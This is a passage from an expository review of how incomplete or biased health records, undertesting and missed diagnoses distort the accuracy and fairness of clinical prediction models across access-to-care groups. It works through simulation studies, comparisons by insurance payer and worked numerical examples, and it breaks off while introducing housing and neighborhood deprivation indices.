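Patients with poor access to care differ from other patients in age, income and illness as well as in how complete their records are, and no one knows exactly what their records lack. Even a precise measurement of a performance gap therefore doesn't show its cause. To isolate the effect of incomplete or incorrect records, some researchers start with real or simulated patients whose data they treat as complete, delete or falsify part of the data, and compare a model trained on the altered data with one trained on the original. Because nothing else differs between the two runs, any loss of accuracy must come from the altered data.

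### Deleting entries that belong together

In *Mining for Equitable Health* (2022), Getzen, Ungar and colleagues deleted different amounts of data from intensive care patients' records to imitate different levels of access to care. The records came from MIMIC-III, a research database from a Boston hospital. They then compared how well models predicted disease in different groups, including Black and white patients.

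Their method chooses which entries to delete differently from earlier methods. When a patient misses a visit, the diagnosis, test result and prescription can all be missing from the record together. The simplest approach, deleting entries one by one at random, doesn't reproduce this pattern. Getzen and Long told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that a real record tends to contain both diabetes and insulin or neither. The team therefore used a medical knowledge graph, a network of links between related medical events, to choose which entries to delete together.

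Suppose each patient's record contains four signs of diabetes: the diagnosis, a high blood sugar result, a prescription and an eye exam. If each sign has a 50% chance of deletion, independently of the others, 15 out of 16 patients keep at least one. If all four are deleted together half the time, only 8 out of 16 do, even though the average number of deleted entries is the same.

Missing data reduced accuracy more in groups that tend to have less access to care or seek less of it, and the loss was larger when the knowledge graph guided the deletions than when they were random. Models that predicted future diagnoses of hypertension and diabetes showed strong disparities for Black patients. Deletions patterned on poor access can therefore produce a performance gap, and random deletion understates it. However, the records came from intensive care, where every patient has already reached a hospital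 and staff monitor them around the clock, so they started out far fuller than an outpatient clinic's records. The experiment also can't measure the effect of entries that were already missing from the "complete" records.

### When a blank looks like good health

The diabetes model treats an unrecorded diagnosis as the absence of the condition. *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) studies what happens when such missing diagnoses are more common in one group than in another. Missing diagnoses cause harm both when the model is trained on incomplete records and when it uses them to score new patients.

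In this example, two access groups have 1,000 patients each. In both groups, 300 patients have high blood pressure and an 11% risk of developing diabetes, and the other 700 have a 6% risk, so each group has 75 cases. Group A's records are complete, but group B's are missing 120 of the 300 diagnoses of high blood pressure. The combined training data therefore contain 480 patients with a recorded diagnosis, whose risk is 11%, and 1,520 without one, whose average risk is 6.4% because 120 of them have high blood pressure.

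The missing diagnoses do little harm in training, since the model adds 4.6 points of risk for the diagnosis instead of 5. They do much more harm when the model scores patients. The 120 patients in B whose diagnosis is missing get a risk of 6.4% when they should get 11%, so a clinic that phones everyone above 10% calls 300 patients in A and 180 in B. It reaches 33 of the 75 cases in A (44%) and about 20 of the 75 in B (26%).

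Akpinar and colleagues proved a more general version for linear models in which the two groups have the same true inputs. Under-reporting always shrinks the weight of the affected input toward zero, and correlated inputs take over some of its influence. If the clinic selects only the highest scores, it usually selects too few people from the group with more under-reporting, because that group's predictions cluster around the average and fewer reach the top. The opposite can happen when two inputs both raise risk but rarely occur together, such as visits to a pediatrician and visits to an internist, but Akpinar and colleagues found that this seems to be uncommon in real data.

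They tested the theory on 2018 census data from California and on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants. They generated new outcomes from a linear formula fitted to the real data, so that they would know the right answers. They then set between 0% and 90% of one input's values to zero in one group at a time and selected the people with the highest predictions. They measured the excess selection rate, which is the share of a group selected by a model trained on the data with the zeros minus the share selected by a model trained on the complete data. Blanking out education or weekly working hours in the census data lowered the affected group's selection rate, whether the group was men or women, and more blanks generally lowered it further. Blanking out prior convictions did the same in COMPAS.

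Several standard fixes failed. Dropping working hours from the model led it to select too many women, because it could no longer account for their shorter average hours (35.4 a week against 40.1 for men). Multiple imputation, which replaces blanks with plausible values, led to too many selections from the group with missing convictions, because most people with a zero really had no convictions. Training only on people with a nonzero entry recovered the correct weights but made the disparity worse, because the resulting model could not use correlated inputs to partly make up for the blanks, as the ordinary model had.

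Their own method corrects the weights and then replaces each zero with the average true value among people in the same group whose records show a zero. In the example above, 120 of the 820 patients in B without a recorded diagnosis have high blood pressure, so the model would use 0.146 instead of 0 for all 820. Their predicted risk becomes 6.7%, which is right on average. In the COMPAS experiment, this method considerably reduced the disparity without visibly reducing accuracy. But the clinic still can't tell which 120 patients to call. All 820 stay below the 10% threshold, so the clinic still finds only 26% of the cases in B. The method also requires knowing each patient's group and how often that group's entries go missing.

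The group with worse access to care sometimes has the fuller records. American government databases often contain medical claims for people on Medicaid but not for people with private insurance. Akpinar and colleagues studied this gap using birth data from a U.S. county and a model that predicts whether child protective services will remove a newborn from the family within three years. When they set the behavioral health entries of mothers without Medicaid to zero, the model selected Medicaid families about 10% more often than before. The true effect may be larger, since many of those entries were probably missing already. The change in selection rates does not show whether the additional families were at high risk.

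### Missing tests as a clue

Missing laboratory results are easier to handle because they at least show up as blanks in the model's input. Developers can impute a value or add a missing indicator, an input that is 1 when there is no result. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study of bloodstream infections from central lines (catheters in large veins), found that indicators generally gave better discrimination and calibration than the other methods it tested. One reason is that doctors order more tests for sicker patients, so a missing result is a mild sign of good health.

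For patients with poor access to care, a missing result may mean only that nobody ordered the test. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) counted test orders early in the hospital stay in MIMIC-III. Patients who died averaged 7.57 orders and survivors 5.68, but Black patients averaged 5.24. A model that links fewer orders to lower risk could therefore underestimate Black patients' risk if they had fewer orders because they received less attention rather than because they were healthier. The study also found that imputation methods with similar overall performance can affect marginalized groups differently.

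*Missingness and Equity of Clinical Model Predictive Performance* (2023), a University of Pennsylvania dissertation, looked for this problem in a model used to direct palliative care. No method of handling missing data removed the disparities in the model's predictions. Missing indicators produced the largest disparities, which would have directed more palliative care to white patients. These results do not contradict the infection study, because the dissertation covers one site and the infection study covers a different condition. The same method could also give both the best overall score and the widest gap.

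*Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) simulated data in which the chance of a missing value depended on both another input and the outcome. Every form of imputation used during development made the model perform worse in use, especially in calibration. All the methods for handling gaps in the test data also gave biased estimates of the model's performance. Poor access could easily create this pattern of missing values, since illness makes people seek tests and cost or distance keeps some of them away.

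### When diagnoses are missing from the outcome

If, in the example of groups A and B, B's inputs were instead complete but doctors missed a random third of its cases, only 50 of B's 75 cases would be on record. How much harm the missing cases do depends on whether the model can distinguish the two groups.

If the model can't tell groups A and B apart, it averages A's correct outcomes with B's incomplete ones. It then predicts a risk of 9.2% instead of 11% for patients with high blood pressure, and 5% instead of 6% for the others. Every prediction is a sixth too low, so the clinic phones nobody in either group.

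If the inputs include something that separates the groups, such as the number of visits, the model can fit each group separately. It gives patients in group A the correct risks, but gives patients in group B risks of 7.3% and 4%. The clinic then phones 300 people in group A and nobody in group B, although the two groups are equally ill.

Checking this second model against the recorded outcomes shows few signs of a problem. The average predicted risk in B is 5%, the same as the recorded event rate, and the AUC is 0.576 in A and 0.574 in B. Sensitivity is 44% in A and zero in B, but a researcher could attribute that to B being healthier, as the records suggest. Missing inputs are easier to detect than missing diagnoses because the outcomes are still correct and show that the model finds fewer of B's cases. When diagnoses are missing, the researcher tests the model against the same faulty outcomes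 used to train it.

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) tested how differences between groups affect the harm from wrong labels in medical images. It relabeled a random 25% of one group's positive images as negative, trained ten models on these labels and ten on the original ones, and tested all of them on correct labels. The wrong labels did more harm when the models could easily tell the groups apart. When they couldn't, performance mostly recovered because the models learned from the correctly labeled group what disease looks like in both. Models can probably distinguish patients with different access to care quite easily in health records. For example, the diabetes model that Zink and colleagues built uses the number of procedures and medications as inputs.

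Training on more patients with poor access to care would not correct their missing diagnoses. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) varied how many members of a disadvantaged group were in the training data, from all of them to none. The sensitivity gap stayed about the same in every dataset, which the paper describes as surprising. The study leaves open whether this would hold for rare groups with unusual symptoms, but it suggests that the number of patients is often a smaller problem than the quality of their records.

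### Who gets tested

Doctors do not choose whom to test at random, so assuming that diagnoses are missed at random is convenient but unrealistic. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, studied models whose training data count every untested patient as healthy. Many models that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, do this because they define the condition by laboratory tests. Chang and colleagues use the term "disparate censorship" when testing rates differ between groups, and "undertesting" when they differ between patients of equal risk.

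The researchers simulated two groups of equal size and calculated each patient's severity score from ten inputs. Everyone with a score of at least 5 had the disease. Doctors in one group tested everyone who scored 5 or higher, while doctors in the other used a threshold that the researchers raised step by step from 5 to 7. Patients below their group's threshold had only a small chance of being tested. The researchers trained one model on whether patients actually had the disease and another on the test results, then scored both against patients' true disease status.

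When the undertested group was the sicker one, the gaps between the groups in AUC and cross-group AUC both grew as the testing threshold rose. When the undertested group was the healthier one, the AUC gap never exceeded 0.01 and the cross-group gap stayed between 0.04 and 0.06, even when doctors missed nearly all of that group's cases. Chang and colleagues explain that most of the sick patients are in the higher-risk group, so undertesting it corrupts far more of the training data.

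They also simulated a disease whose signs differ between the two groups, as the signs of heart attacks do between women and men. The gaps widened as the signs of disease diverged and as testing became less equal. In theory, there should be no gap if the groups are identical in both inputs and disease. Undertesting can still be harmful in that case, because the model can understate everyone's risk while both groups have the same AUC, as in the example in which the model cannot tell A from B.

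When comparing groups with different access to care, the worrying case is a group that is both sicker and undertested. KFF's figures on worsening health make this combination plausible. But the simulation assumed that tests were perfectly accurate and that the inputs were complete and predicted the disease perfectly. Patients with poor access often lack both inputs and diagnoses, so the data given to the model would make them look healthier than they are.

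Chang and colleagues then compared real testing rates in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston hospital database, across 337,630 admissions of white patients and 80,293 of Black patients. Black patients were significantly less likely to get blood counts, blood cultures, chest X-rays and several other common tests. This establishes disparate censorship but not undertesting, because the researchers did not match patients by risk.

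### How missed diagnoses change measured sensitivity

Chang and colleagues could score their models against patients' true outcomes because they had simulated those outcomes. A researcher with only health records has to rely on recorded cases, which can make the estimated sensitivity too high or too low.

In the earlier group of 1,000 patients with poor access, doctors diagnosed only 60 of the 100 diabetes cases. The model flags 60 of the 100 cases and 180 of the 900 non-cases, so its true sensitivity is 60%, its specificity is 80% and its balanced accuracy is 70%. The measured values depend on which 40 cases the doctors missed.

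| Cases that doctors miss | Diagnosed cases flagged (of 60) | Undiagnosed cases flagged (of 40) | Measured sensitivity | Measured balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly low scores | 45 | 15 | 75% | 77.1% |
| Random | 36 | 24 | 60% | 69.1% |
| Mostly high scores | 30 | 30 | 50% | 63.8% |

The situation in the first row is likely when doctors and the model rely on the same information. A doctor who sees high blood pressure and rising weight orders a blood sugar test, and the same two entries raise the model's score. A patient with diabetes but neither entry gets no test and a low score, so the model's failure never appears in the data. If sensitivity were 70% in a group with good access and no missed diagnoses, it would appear 5 points higher for patients with poor access, when it is actually 10 points lower.

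The case in the last row can occur only if the model identifies high-risk people whom doctors don't test. A model could do this by using older entries from before a patient lost insurance. It would correctly flag the patient, but because the patient never comes back for the test, the researcher would count a false alarm.

Measured specificity barely changes in these scenarios, staying between 77.7% and 79.3%, because the 40 undiagnosed patients are counted as non-cases alongside 900 true non-cases. Nearly all of the error is in sensitivity, the measure that matters most for finding underserved patients.

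### Attempts to find and correct the cause

Some newer methods try to infer the true course of disease from the recorded data. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) uses a hidden Markov model, which treats the true onset of disease as an unseen event that may come well before diagnosis. In simulations, the underdiagnosed group had 1.34 times as many cases as an uncorrected model predicted. The correction reduced this ratio to 1.02. The method still improved calibration when the simulation broke some of the method's assumptions, but its estimates of the underlying disease process became less accurate.

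The same study applied the method to real records of chronic kidney disease. Among patients without diabetes, the ratio fell from 1.55 to 1.01 when the researchers used an estimate of the rate at which these patients would be diagnosed under different conditions. This result is weaker evidence than the simulation because nobody can observe that rate. It shows that the corrected model agrees with the estimate, which may be wrong.

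Correcting for missed diagnoses helps only if missed diagnoses are causing the gap. *KAISEN* (2026), a system for auditing clinical risk models, includes a diagnostic that is meant to tell whether a gap comes from the model or from errors in the recorded outcomes. When the researchers simulated one cause at a time in a diabetes task, only the indicator for that cause rose. In 48 simulations with both causes present, the diagnostic attributed the gap to the model in 21 and to the recorded outcomes in 27, so a user would have found only one of the two causes each time.

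In another set of 48 runs, the model caused a disparity every time, but the diagnostic examined inputs unrelated to the disparity. It reported no material disparity in 36 runs and attributed the disparity to the outcomes in the other 12. Real access groups are likely to have both problems at once, and researchers seldom know in advance which inputs to examine.

### How incomplete real records are

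Simulations need a realistic deletion rate, which researchers can estimate by comparing a hospital's records with a fuller source. *Continuity and Completeness of Electronic Health Record Data* compared the records of 39,268 people at National Taiwan University Hospital who took oral diabetes drugs with Taiwan's national insurance database, which covers care at all providers. It defined records as continuous if they contained at least one visit or prescription in every 90-day period. It defined completeness as the number of visits in the hospital's records divided by the number in the national database. A patient with 12 visits in a year, 3 of them at this hospital, would have a completeness of 25%.

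Neither number measures access directly. A healthy person who needs no care for six months fails the continuity test, and so does a sick person who can't afford any. Completeness accounts for care received elsewhere but not for care a patient needed and never received, so a patient who needed ten visits and could afford only one, at this hospital, would score 100%. In the United States, the measure also can't account for periods when a patient was uninsured, because insurance claims contain nothing about them.

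Researchers should consider continuity when they decide how to delete data. A patient who stays away for 90 days loses every entry from that period, so the gap is closer to the linked deletions that Getzen and colleagues use than to blanking out one input at a time. Akpinar and colleagues estimate the rate of missing entries by assuming that entries disappear at random within each group, and long absences make that assumption doubtful.

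The deletion rate largely determines the size of a simulated gap. In the blood pressure example, the clinic finds 26% of B's cases when 120 of the 300 diagnoses are missing. If only 30 were missing, it would find about 40%, close to the 44% in A. Each result is correct under its assumptions, so choosing between them for a real clinic requires an estimate of what is missing from its patients' records. Insurance claims can't provide that estimate for care that patients never received, so researchers have to ask the patients, as Zink and colleagues did when they compared the conditions that All of Us participants reported with the participants' records.

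## Comparisons by type of insurance

Almost every American hospital record shows who pays the bill, so researchers often compare access groups by dividing a model's test results by payer. They train one model on patients from all groups, test it on patients it has not seen, and compute the error rate or AUC separately for people with Medicaid, Medicare and private insurance. Studies differ on which group gets the worst predictions, and much of this variation has little to do with access.

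### Error rates that follow event rates

*Can AI Help Reduce Disparities in General Medical and Mental Health Care?* (Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi, 2019) compared model error rates by insurance type in two hospital settings and found gaps in opposite directions. The first model predicted death in the hospital from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive care stays in the Boston database MIMIC-III. The second predicted whether psychiatric patients would be readmitted within 30 days, using 4,214 notes from 3,202 patients at a New England hospital. Both were logistic regressions that used the 5,000 most frequent words in the notes as inputs. The intensive care model had an AUC of 0.84 and a much higher error rate for publicly insured patients than for privately insured ones. In the psychiatric model, privately insured patients had the highest error rate.

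The error rate here is one minus plain accuracy, so it depends on how common the outcome is. If specificity is higher than sensitivity, as it usually is when a model flags few people, a group with more cases has a higher error rate even when the model finds the same share of cases in each group. *Peeking into a black box* (Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard, 2022) tested another model on the same Boston database and measured a sensitivity of 25.5% and a specificity of 97.9%. Death rates in its data were 15.3% for Medicare stays and 10.2% for privately insured stays. If the model had that sensitivity and specificity in both groups, its error rate would be 13.2% for Medicare and 9.5% for private insurance.

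Both gaps that Chen and colleagues found fit this pattern. Publicly insured patients died in the hospital more often, and privately insured patients returned to the psychiatric hospital more often. In each setting, the group with more events had more errors, so the reversal between settings may not be evidence of how well the model found either group's cases.

The two groups also had different illnesses. In intensive care, notes on publicly insured patients dealt more with dialysis and pacemakers, while notes on privately insured patients dealt more with fractures and lymphoma. Chen and colleagues suggest that notes predict outcomes better for the group that uses a care setting more regularly. They take this to be publicly insured patients in intensive care and privately insured patients in psychiatry. But those groups had higher error rates, which is evidence against the suggestion.

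When most patients have the predicted outcome, a high event rate can make a model look better instead of worse. Davoudi, Sajdeya and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models*, predicted which of 14,263 orthopedic surgery patients in Florida would have an average pain score above 4 out of 10 on the day after surgery. The table gives approximate results calculated from their published ratios.

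| | Private | Medicare | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 6,107 | 5,583 | 2,573 |
| Event rate | 60.8% | 51.2% | 82.0% |
| Sensitivity | 87% | 64% | 99% |
| Specificity | 34% | 67% | 4% |
| Plain accuracy | 66% | 65% | 82% |
| Balanced accuracy | 60% | 65% | 52% |

The model's plain accuracy is highest for patients with public insurance, but it flags nearly all of them, and flagging every one would be just as accurate. Its balanced accuracy for this group is little better than chance. Insurance type was the second most important input, after age, which probably helped push these patients' scores above the threshold.

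Davoudi and colleagues called a model biased on a measure if a group's value was less than 0.8 or more than 1.25 times the value for privately insured patients. Plain accuracy for publicly insured patients was 1.24 times as high, just within these limits, but their false alarm rate was 1.45 times as high, so the model counted as biased on that measure.

The "public" group included some uninsured patients who paid for themselves. The "private" group included people in Medicare HMOs, which are managed care plans for Medicare members, so it contained some older patients. Another hospital could sort the same patients differently and get a different gap between the groups.

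### A gap that disappeared and came back

Comparing groups with similar event rates avoids part of this problem. Röösli and colleagues did this for a neural network that other teams had already used as a benchmark dozens of times. It predicts death in the hospital from 17 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, taken during the first 48 hours of intensive care.

On the Boston test data, the model had an AUC of 0.861 and an accuracy of 89.6%, compared with 88.4% for flagging nobody. It flagged only 25.5% of the patients who died and left 97.9% of the survivors unflagged, so its balanced accuracy was (25.5% + 97.9%) / 2 = 61.7%. Röösli and colleagues attribute the low sensitivity to class imbalance, since far fewer patients died than survived. The threshold probably matters at least as much, because the model flagged only patients with a predicted risk above 50%, while 11.6% of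 patients died. If its scores were normally distributed like those of groups A and B in the earlier example, the same AUC would allow a balanced accuracy of about 78% at the Youden threshold.

In the Boston test data, 8.5% of Medicaid patients and 8.3% of privately insured patients died, but the AUC was clearly lower for Medicaid patients. Röösli and colleagues then applied the Boston model to patients at Stanford and found no meaningful difference between payers. When they retrained the model on Stanford data, it again did worse for Medicaid patients, although death rates were similar across payers.

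Thin records alone can't easily explain this pattern. The second and third tests both used Stanford patients, whose records were no thinner after the retraining than before. Either the retrained model used those records differently, or the gap appeared or disappeared by chance.

The differences may well be due to chance because there were few deaths. The widths of the published sensitivity intervals imply that the Boston test data contained about 375 deaths and the final Stanford test data about 100. If Medicaid patients made up the same share of the test data as of the full data, the three comparisons had roughly the following numbers.

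| Model and test patients | Deaths, all payers | Deaths, Medicaid | AUC for Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston model, Boston patients | 375 | 24 | Lower than private |
| Boston model, Stanford patients | 650 | 104 | About the same |
| Stanford model, Stanford patients | 100 | 15 | Lower than private |

With 24 deaths among about 280 patients, an AUC of 0.80 would have a confidence interval of about 0.09 on either side. The comparison with by far the most Medicaid deaths found no gap. The other two gaps may still be real, but this result makes them weaker evidence than two separate findings would suggest.

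Uninsured patients are often an even smaller group. *Unsupervised Coverage Sampling to Enhance Clinical Chart Review Coverage* (2025) tested a phenotype algorithm, which uses health records to identify patients who have a particular condition. In a version that used a random sample of patient charts, the AUC was 0.743 for 176 publicly insured patients (95% interval 0.672 to 0.811), 0.698 for 216 privately insured patients (0.626 to 0.764), and 0.642 for 22 patients who paid for their own care (0.423 to 0.857). The last interval runs from worse than chance to very good. When the researchers picked the charts by clustering instead, the three AUCs ranged from 0.733 to 0.737.

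### Medicare and the effect of age

The most precise comparison by type of insurance from an American hospital concerns SOFA-2, a simple score rather than a machine learning model. Doctors use it to judge how sick an intensive care patient is. It adds up points for the failure of six organ systems, giving a total from 0 to 24. In *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested how well the first day's score predicted death in intensive care among 64,015 patients, 4,596 of whom died, at the Boston hospital that supplies the MIMIC data.

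The AUC was 0.82 for patients with Medicaid (95% interval 0.80 to 0.84), 0.81 for those with private insurance (0.79 to 0.82) and 0.73 for those with Medicare (0.72 to 0.74). It also fell with age, from 0.85 among patients aged 18 to 44 to 0.72 among those aged 75 and over, and Ellen and colleagues conclude that age probably explains the Medicare result. A researcher who took Medicare as a sign of poor access would instead attribute this large and statistically solid gap to access.

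The Medicaid result also differs from the one Röösli and colleagues got at the same hospital. The two studies cover partly different years, and SOFA-2 is a fixed sum of points, while Röösli and colleagues tested a trained network. Ellen and colleagues also included much shorter stays and counted deaths in intensive care rather than in the whole hospital. Any of these differences, or chance, could explain the different results, so knowing the hospital and its mix of insurers is not enough to predict whether a model will do worse for Medicaid patients.

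Calibration followed another pattern. Ellen and colleagues turned the scores into predicted risks using a single formula for all patients. The formula overstated risk for privately insured patients, whose actual odds of death were about 34% lower than predicted, and for Medicaid patients (21% lower). It understated risk for Medicare patients (17% higher) and most of all for patients with "other" insurance (73% higher). The Boston model that Röösli and colleagues tested also understated Medicare patients' risk at both hospitals.

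Some studies group Medicaid and Medicare patients together. Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022) did this in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, where they trained five neural networks to predict death in the hospital from 43,005 intensive care stays, again in Boston. They found only small differences between this group and privately insured patients. For SOFA-2, the same grouping would have combined the payer with the highest AUC and the payer with the lowest.

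Meng and colleagues also compared groups defined by ethnicity, gender, marital status and age. Groups with higher death rates tended to have lower AUCs (correlation −0.92). AUC does not depend directly on the death rate, so a more likely reason is that groups with many deaths consist mainly of old and very sick patients, whose similar risks are hard to rank. A payer group with more such patients would have a lower AUC even if its members had excellent access to care.

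### Children on Medicaid

Medicare mainly covers people 65 and older, so comparing types of insurance only among children avoids the largest age difference. Campbell, Bose and Masino (2024), in *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, found that their models worked slightly better for children on Medicaid. They studied 9,554 patients at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and trained four types of model to distinguish children who had just become obese from children with a healthy weight. The main inputs were 70 patterns of diagnoses, such as asthma at one visit or acne at the next. Depending on the type of model, the AUC was 0.79 or 0.80 for children on Medicaid or CHIP, a related public program, and between 0.74 and 0.76 for all other children.

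These figures are averages over 200 random splits of the data. Results from single splits have a standard deviation of about 0.01 in each group, much smaller than the gap. The spread between splits is an imperfect guide to uncertainty, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that the diagnoses most useful to the models were more common among disadvantaged children. Asthma was one of the best predictors, and about 13% of the children on Medicaid had an asthma diagnosis at the visit before their obesity assessment, compared with 7% of the other children. A diagnosis can help a model rank patients only if some of them have it, so the models had more useful information about the children on Medicaid. Poor access to care is expected to have the opposite effect, with diagnoses missing from the record.

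The study counted children as obese if their measured body mass index (BMI) was at or above the 95th percentile for their age and sex. This outcome is a strength of the study because undertesting distorts it less than it distorts a diagnosis of diabetes. Clinics measure many children who have no sign of a weight problem, and the result does not depend on whether a doctor records a diagnosis.

The study began with 49,694 matched case-control pairs and kept a pair only if both children had a recorded BMI at two consecutive visits. The case had to go from not obese to obese, and the control had to have a healthy BMI both times. These rules and missing insurance information removed just over 90% of the pairs, leaving 4,777. Children who rarely see a doctor are especially likely to lack one of the measurements. The Medicaid group therefore probably had better access to care than Medicaid patients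 in general, and the study can't show how well the models would work for the children it left out.

The matched design also limits how the figures can be interpreted. Matching gave cases and controls the same mix of sexes and almost the same mix of ages, but it did not make children on Medicaid similar to other children. It also fixed the overall event rate at 50%, and the rates work out to 59% among children on Medicaid and 46% among the rest. A clinic would see a far lower rate of new cases, so it would need to correct the models' predicted risks before using them. Because controls needed a healthy BMI, the comparison left out children who were overweight but not obese, who are probably the hardest to classify.

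Another model from the same hospital showed no significant difference in performance by type of insurance. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* (Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts emergencies such as cardiac arrest and unplanned intubation in the pediatric intensive care unit. It was trained on admissions from 2014 to 2020 and tested on 5,144 patients from 2021 and 2022, including 2,539 with private insurance and 2,378 with Medicaid. The overall AUC was 0.95 (95% interval 0.94 to 0.96) two hours before an emergency and 0.93 (0.92 to 0.94) twelve hours before.

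The payer groups were large, but only 285 patients had an emergency. If emergencies were equally common in both groups, each group had about 130 to 140 of these patients, and the study could have missed an AUC gap of up to about 0.03. A larger gap would have been surprising, because nearly all of the model's 550 inputs are drugs, laboratory results and vital signs that staff record during the stay. A child who had not seen a doctor for two years before admission would still be on the same monitors as every other child in the unit.

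### Missed findings and a low-income program

The clearest sign that a model misses disease more often in Medicaid patients comes from chest X-rays. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to recognize diseases in several sets of images. Only the set from a Boston hospital, with 371,858 X-rays of 65,079 patients, included insurance type. Among patients who had a disease, the model labeled the X-ray "no finding" more often for those on Medicaid. Medicaid patients also had fewer false alarms.

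The model misses more findings in Medicaid patients but raises fewer false alarms, which suggests that their disease scores tend to be lower, as in group B of the earlier example. If the model were just less reliable for these patients, both kinds of error would probably be more common. Sparse medical histories can't have lowered the scores, because the model's only input is the image.

One possible cause is how diseases were recorded in the training data. A program extracted them from radiologists' written reports, so any disease that the radiologists or the program missed was not recorded. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspect that the model amplifies existing underdiagnosis. They point out that nobody had checked whether the program works equally well for different groups of patients.

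Differences in age and illness could also contribute to the gap. The model missed the most findings in patients under 20, and patients who were both under 20 and on Medicaid were among the worst affected. The researchers left Medicare out of the payer results because it is closely linked to age, but they did not compare Medicaid patients with other patients of the same age, so age could explain some of the remaining gap. They also used the same threshold for all groups. In a group that is healthier on average, even a well-calibrated model will give lower scores and miss a larger share of cases at that threshold. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reply that a higher rate of missed disease is unfair even if it results from lower prevalence, because missed patients go without treatment. This is a strong argument for reporting the gap, but it does not establish the cause.

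The size of the gap is also less certain than the published intervals suggest. The researchers trained the model five times from different random starting points and tested it on the same patients each time, so the intervals reflect differences between training runs but not chance differences in which patients were in the test set. The comparison also left out about 100,000 X-rays because the hospital had insurance data only for patients who had been admitted to intensive care.

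Researchers can compare payers in South Korea, where almost everyone has coverage. National Health Insurance covers over 97% of the population, and a separate program, Medical Aid, covers people with low incomes. In *Development and Temporal Validation of Machine Learning Models for Hyponatremia Risk*, Lee and Jun (2026) used insurance claims to predict hyponatremia, or low blood sodium, which raises the risk of falls in older people. They trained their models on 4,810 people aged 65 or over and tested them on 648,586 from a later year.

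The best model had an AUC of 0.747 (95% interval 0.727 to 0.766) among 593,445 people with National Health Insurance and 0.669 (0.612 to 0.722) among 46,001 people on Medical Aid. Only 82 people on Medical Aid were cases, compared with 589 people with National Health Insurance. The observed gap in AUC was 0.078, but the intervals imply that the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.14.

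Lee and Jun doubt that low income is the specific cause. The AUC was just as low among people aged 75 and over (0.675) and among those with the most chronic illness (0.665). They argue that people within each of these groups have similar risks to one another, which makes them harder for the model to tell apart. Hyponatremia was almost twice as common among Medical Aid members, which fits this explanation. But Lee and Jun did not test it by comparing Medical Aid members with other people of the same age and health. They call for a formal evaluation of fairness.

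The claims also contain no sodium measurements, so a person counted as a case only if a doctor recorded the diagnosis or prescribed a specific treatment. Lee and Jun argue that missed cases can only make the model look worse than it is. That would be true if doctors missed cases at random, but if they mostly missed cases among people with low scores, as in the earlier diabetes example, the AUC would look too high. The study also excluded anyone without a prescription in the five months before the start date or the three months after it, which left out many people who rarely see a doctor.

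### What payer type can show about access

Comparing payers would reveal only part of an access gap, even with perfect outcome data. Suppose a model finds 65% of cases among people who get care when they need it, but only 55% among people who skip care because of cost. If the disease were equally common in all groups and KFF's rates of skipped care applied (62% of the uninsured and 30% of the insured), sensitivity would be 58.8% among the uninsured and 62.0% among the insured. The 10-point gap would shrink to 3.2 points. A study would need about 1,800 cases in each payer group for the 95% interval around a gap of that size to exclude zero. As far as their case counts can be worked out, none of the payer comparisons of AUC described here has close to that many cases in its low-income group.

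Most of these studies compare Medicaid with private insurance. Both groups have coverage, so the contrast in access may be even weaker. Uninsured patients are either too few to analyze or grouped with other patients. For example, of the 5,144 patients in the pediatric intensive care study's test data, 15 were in charity care and 117 were self-paying or had some other arrangement.

The effect of thin records is also hard to see because most of the American results come from hospital patients, who have already reached care and whose records fill up quickly once they arrive. Missed care should do more harm to a model that predicts an adult's future diabetes from years of clinic visits, but none of these American studies compares payers for such a model. The studies are also less independent than their number suggests, since five used data from the same Boston hospital and two came from the same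 children's hospital in Philadelphia.

Comparing payer types is still useful for checking a particular model, because worse predictions put Medicaid patients at a disadvantage whether the cause is access, illness or how the model was trained. But the result applies only to that model in that setting. The Medicaid gap disappeared at Stanford and returned after retraining, so a hospital can't rely on another hospital's result, or on its own result for an earlier version of the model.

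The hospital also can't tell what to change from a payer gap in AUC or error rate. If the model understates Medicaid patients' risks, correcting the predictions or lowering the threshold would help. If their records contain too little information to separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones, neither change would improve the ranking, and the hospital would need better data. Calibration by payer, which Röösli and colleagues, Ellen and colleagues, and Lee and Jun all examined, helps distinguish these cases. At the Boston hospital, the neural network slightly overstated Medicaid patients' risk, and the SOFA-2 formula also overstated it. The model retrained at Stanford understated risk for every payer group, including Medicaid. In Korea, predictions for Medical Aid members were well calibrated after a correction applied to everyone, although that result depends on doctors having diagnosed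 the cases.

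## Comparisons by housing and neighborhood

Researchers can also use patients' addresses to group them by access to care. Unlike with groups based on payer, a patient's group doesn't change just because they turn 65. Researchers rate either the home or the area around it. When they have applied both ratings to the same patients, they have identified largely different people with each and sometimes reached different conclusions about who gets the worse predictions.

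### Rating a home and rating an area

The HOUSES index (housing-based socioeconomic status) combines the value, floor area, number of bedrooms and number of bathrooms of a patient's home. American counties and cities keep these figures for property tax. Researchers match them to the address in the patient's medical record, convert each to standard deviations above or below the average, and add the four results. A home one standard deviation below average on all four measures scores −4. Studies usually compare patients in the lowest quarter with everyone else.

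The Area Deprivation Index uses census figures on residents to rate census block groups, small areas that usually have between 600 and 3,000 people. The national version ranks block groups from 1 to 100, with 100 the most deprived, and the state version ranks them from 1 to 10 within the state.

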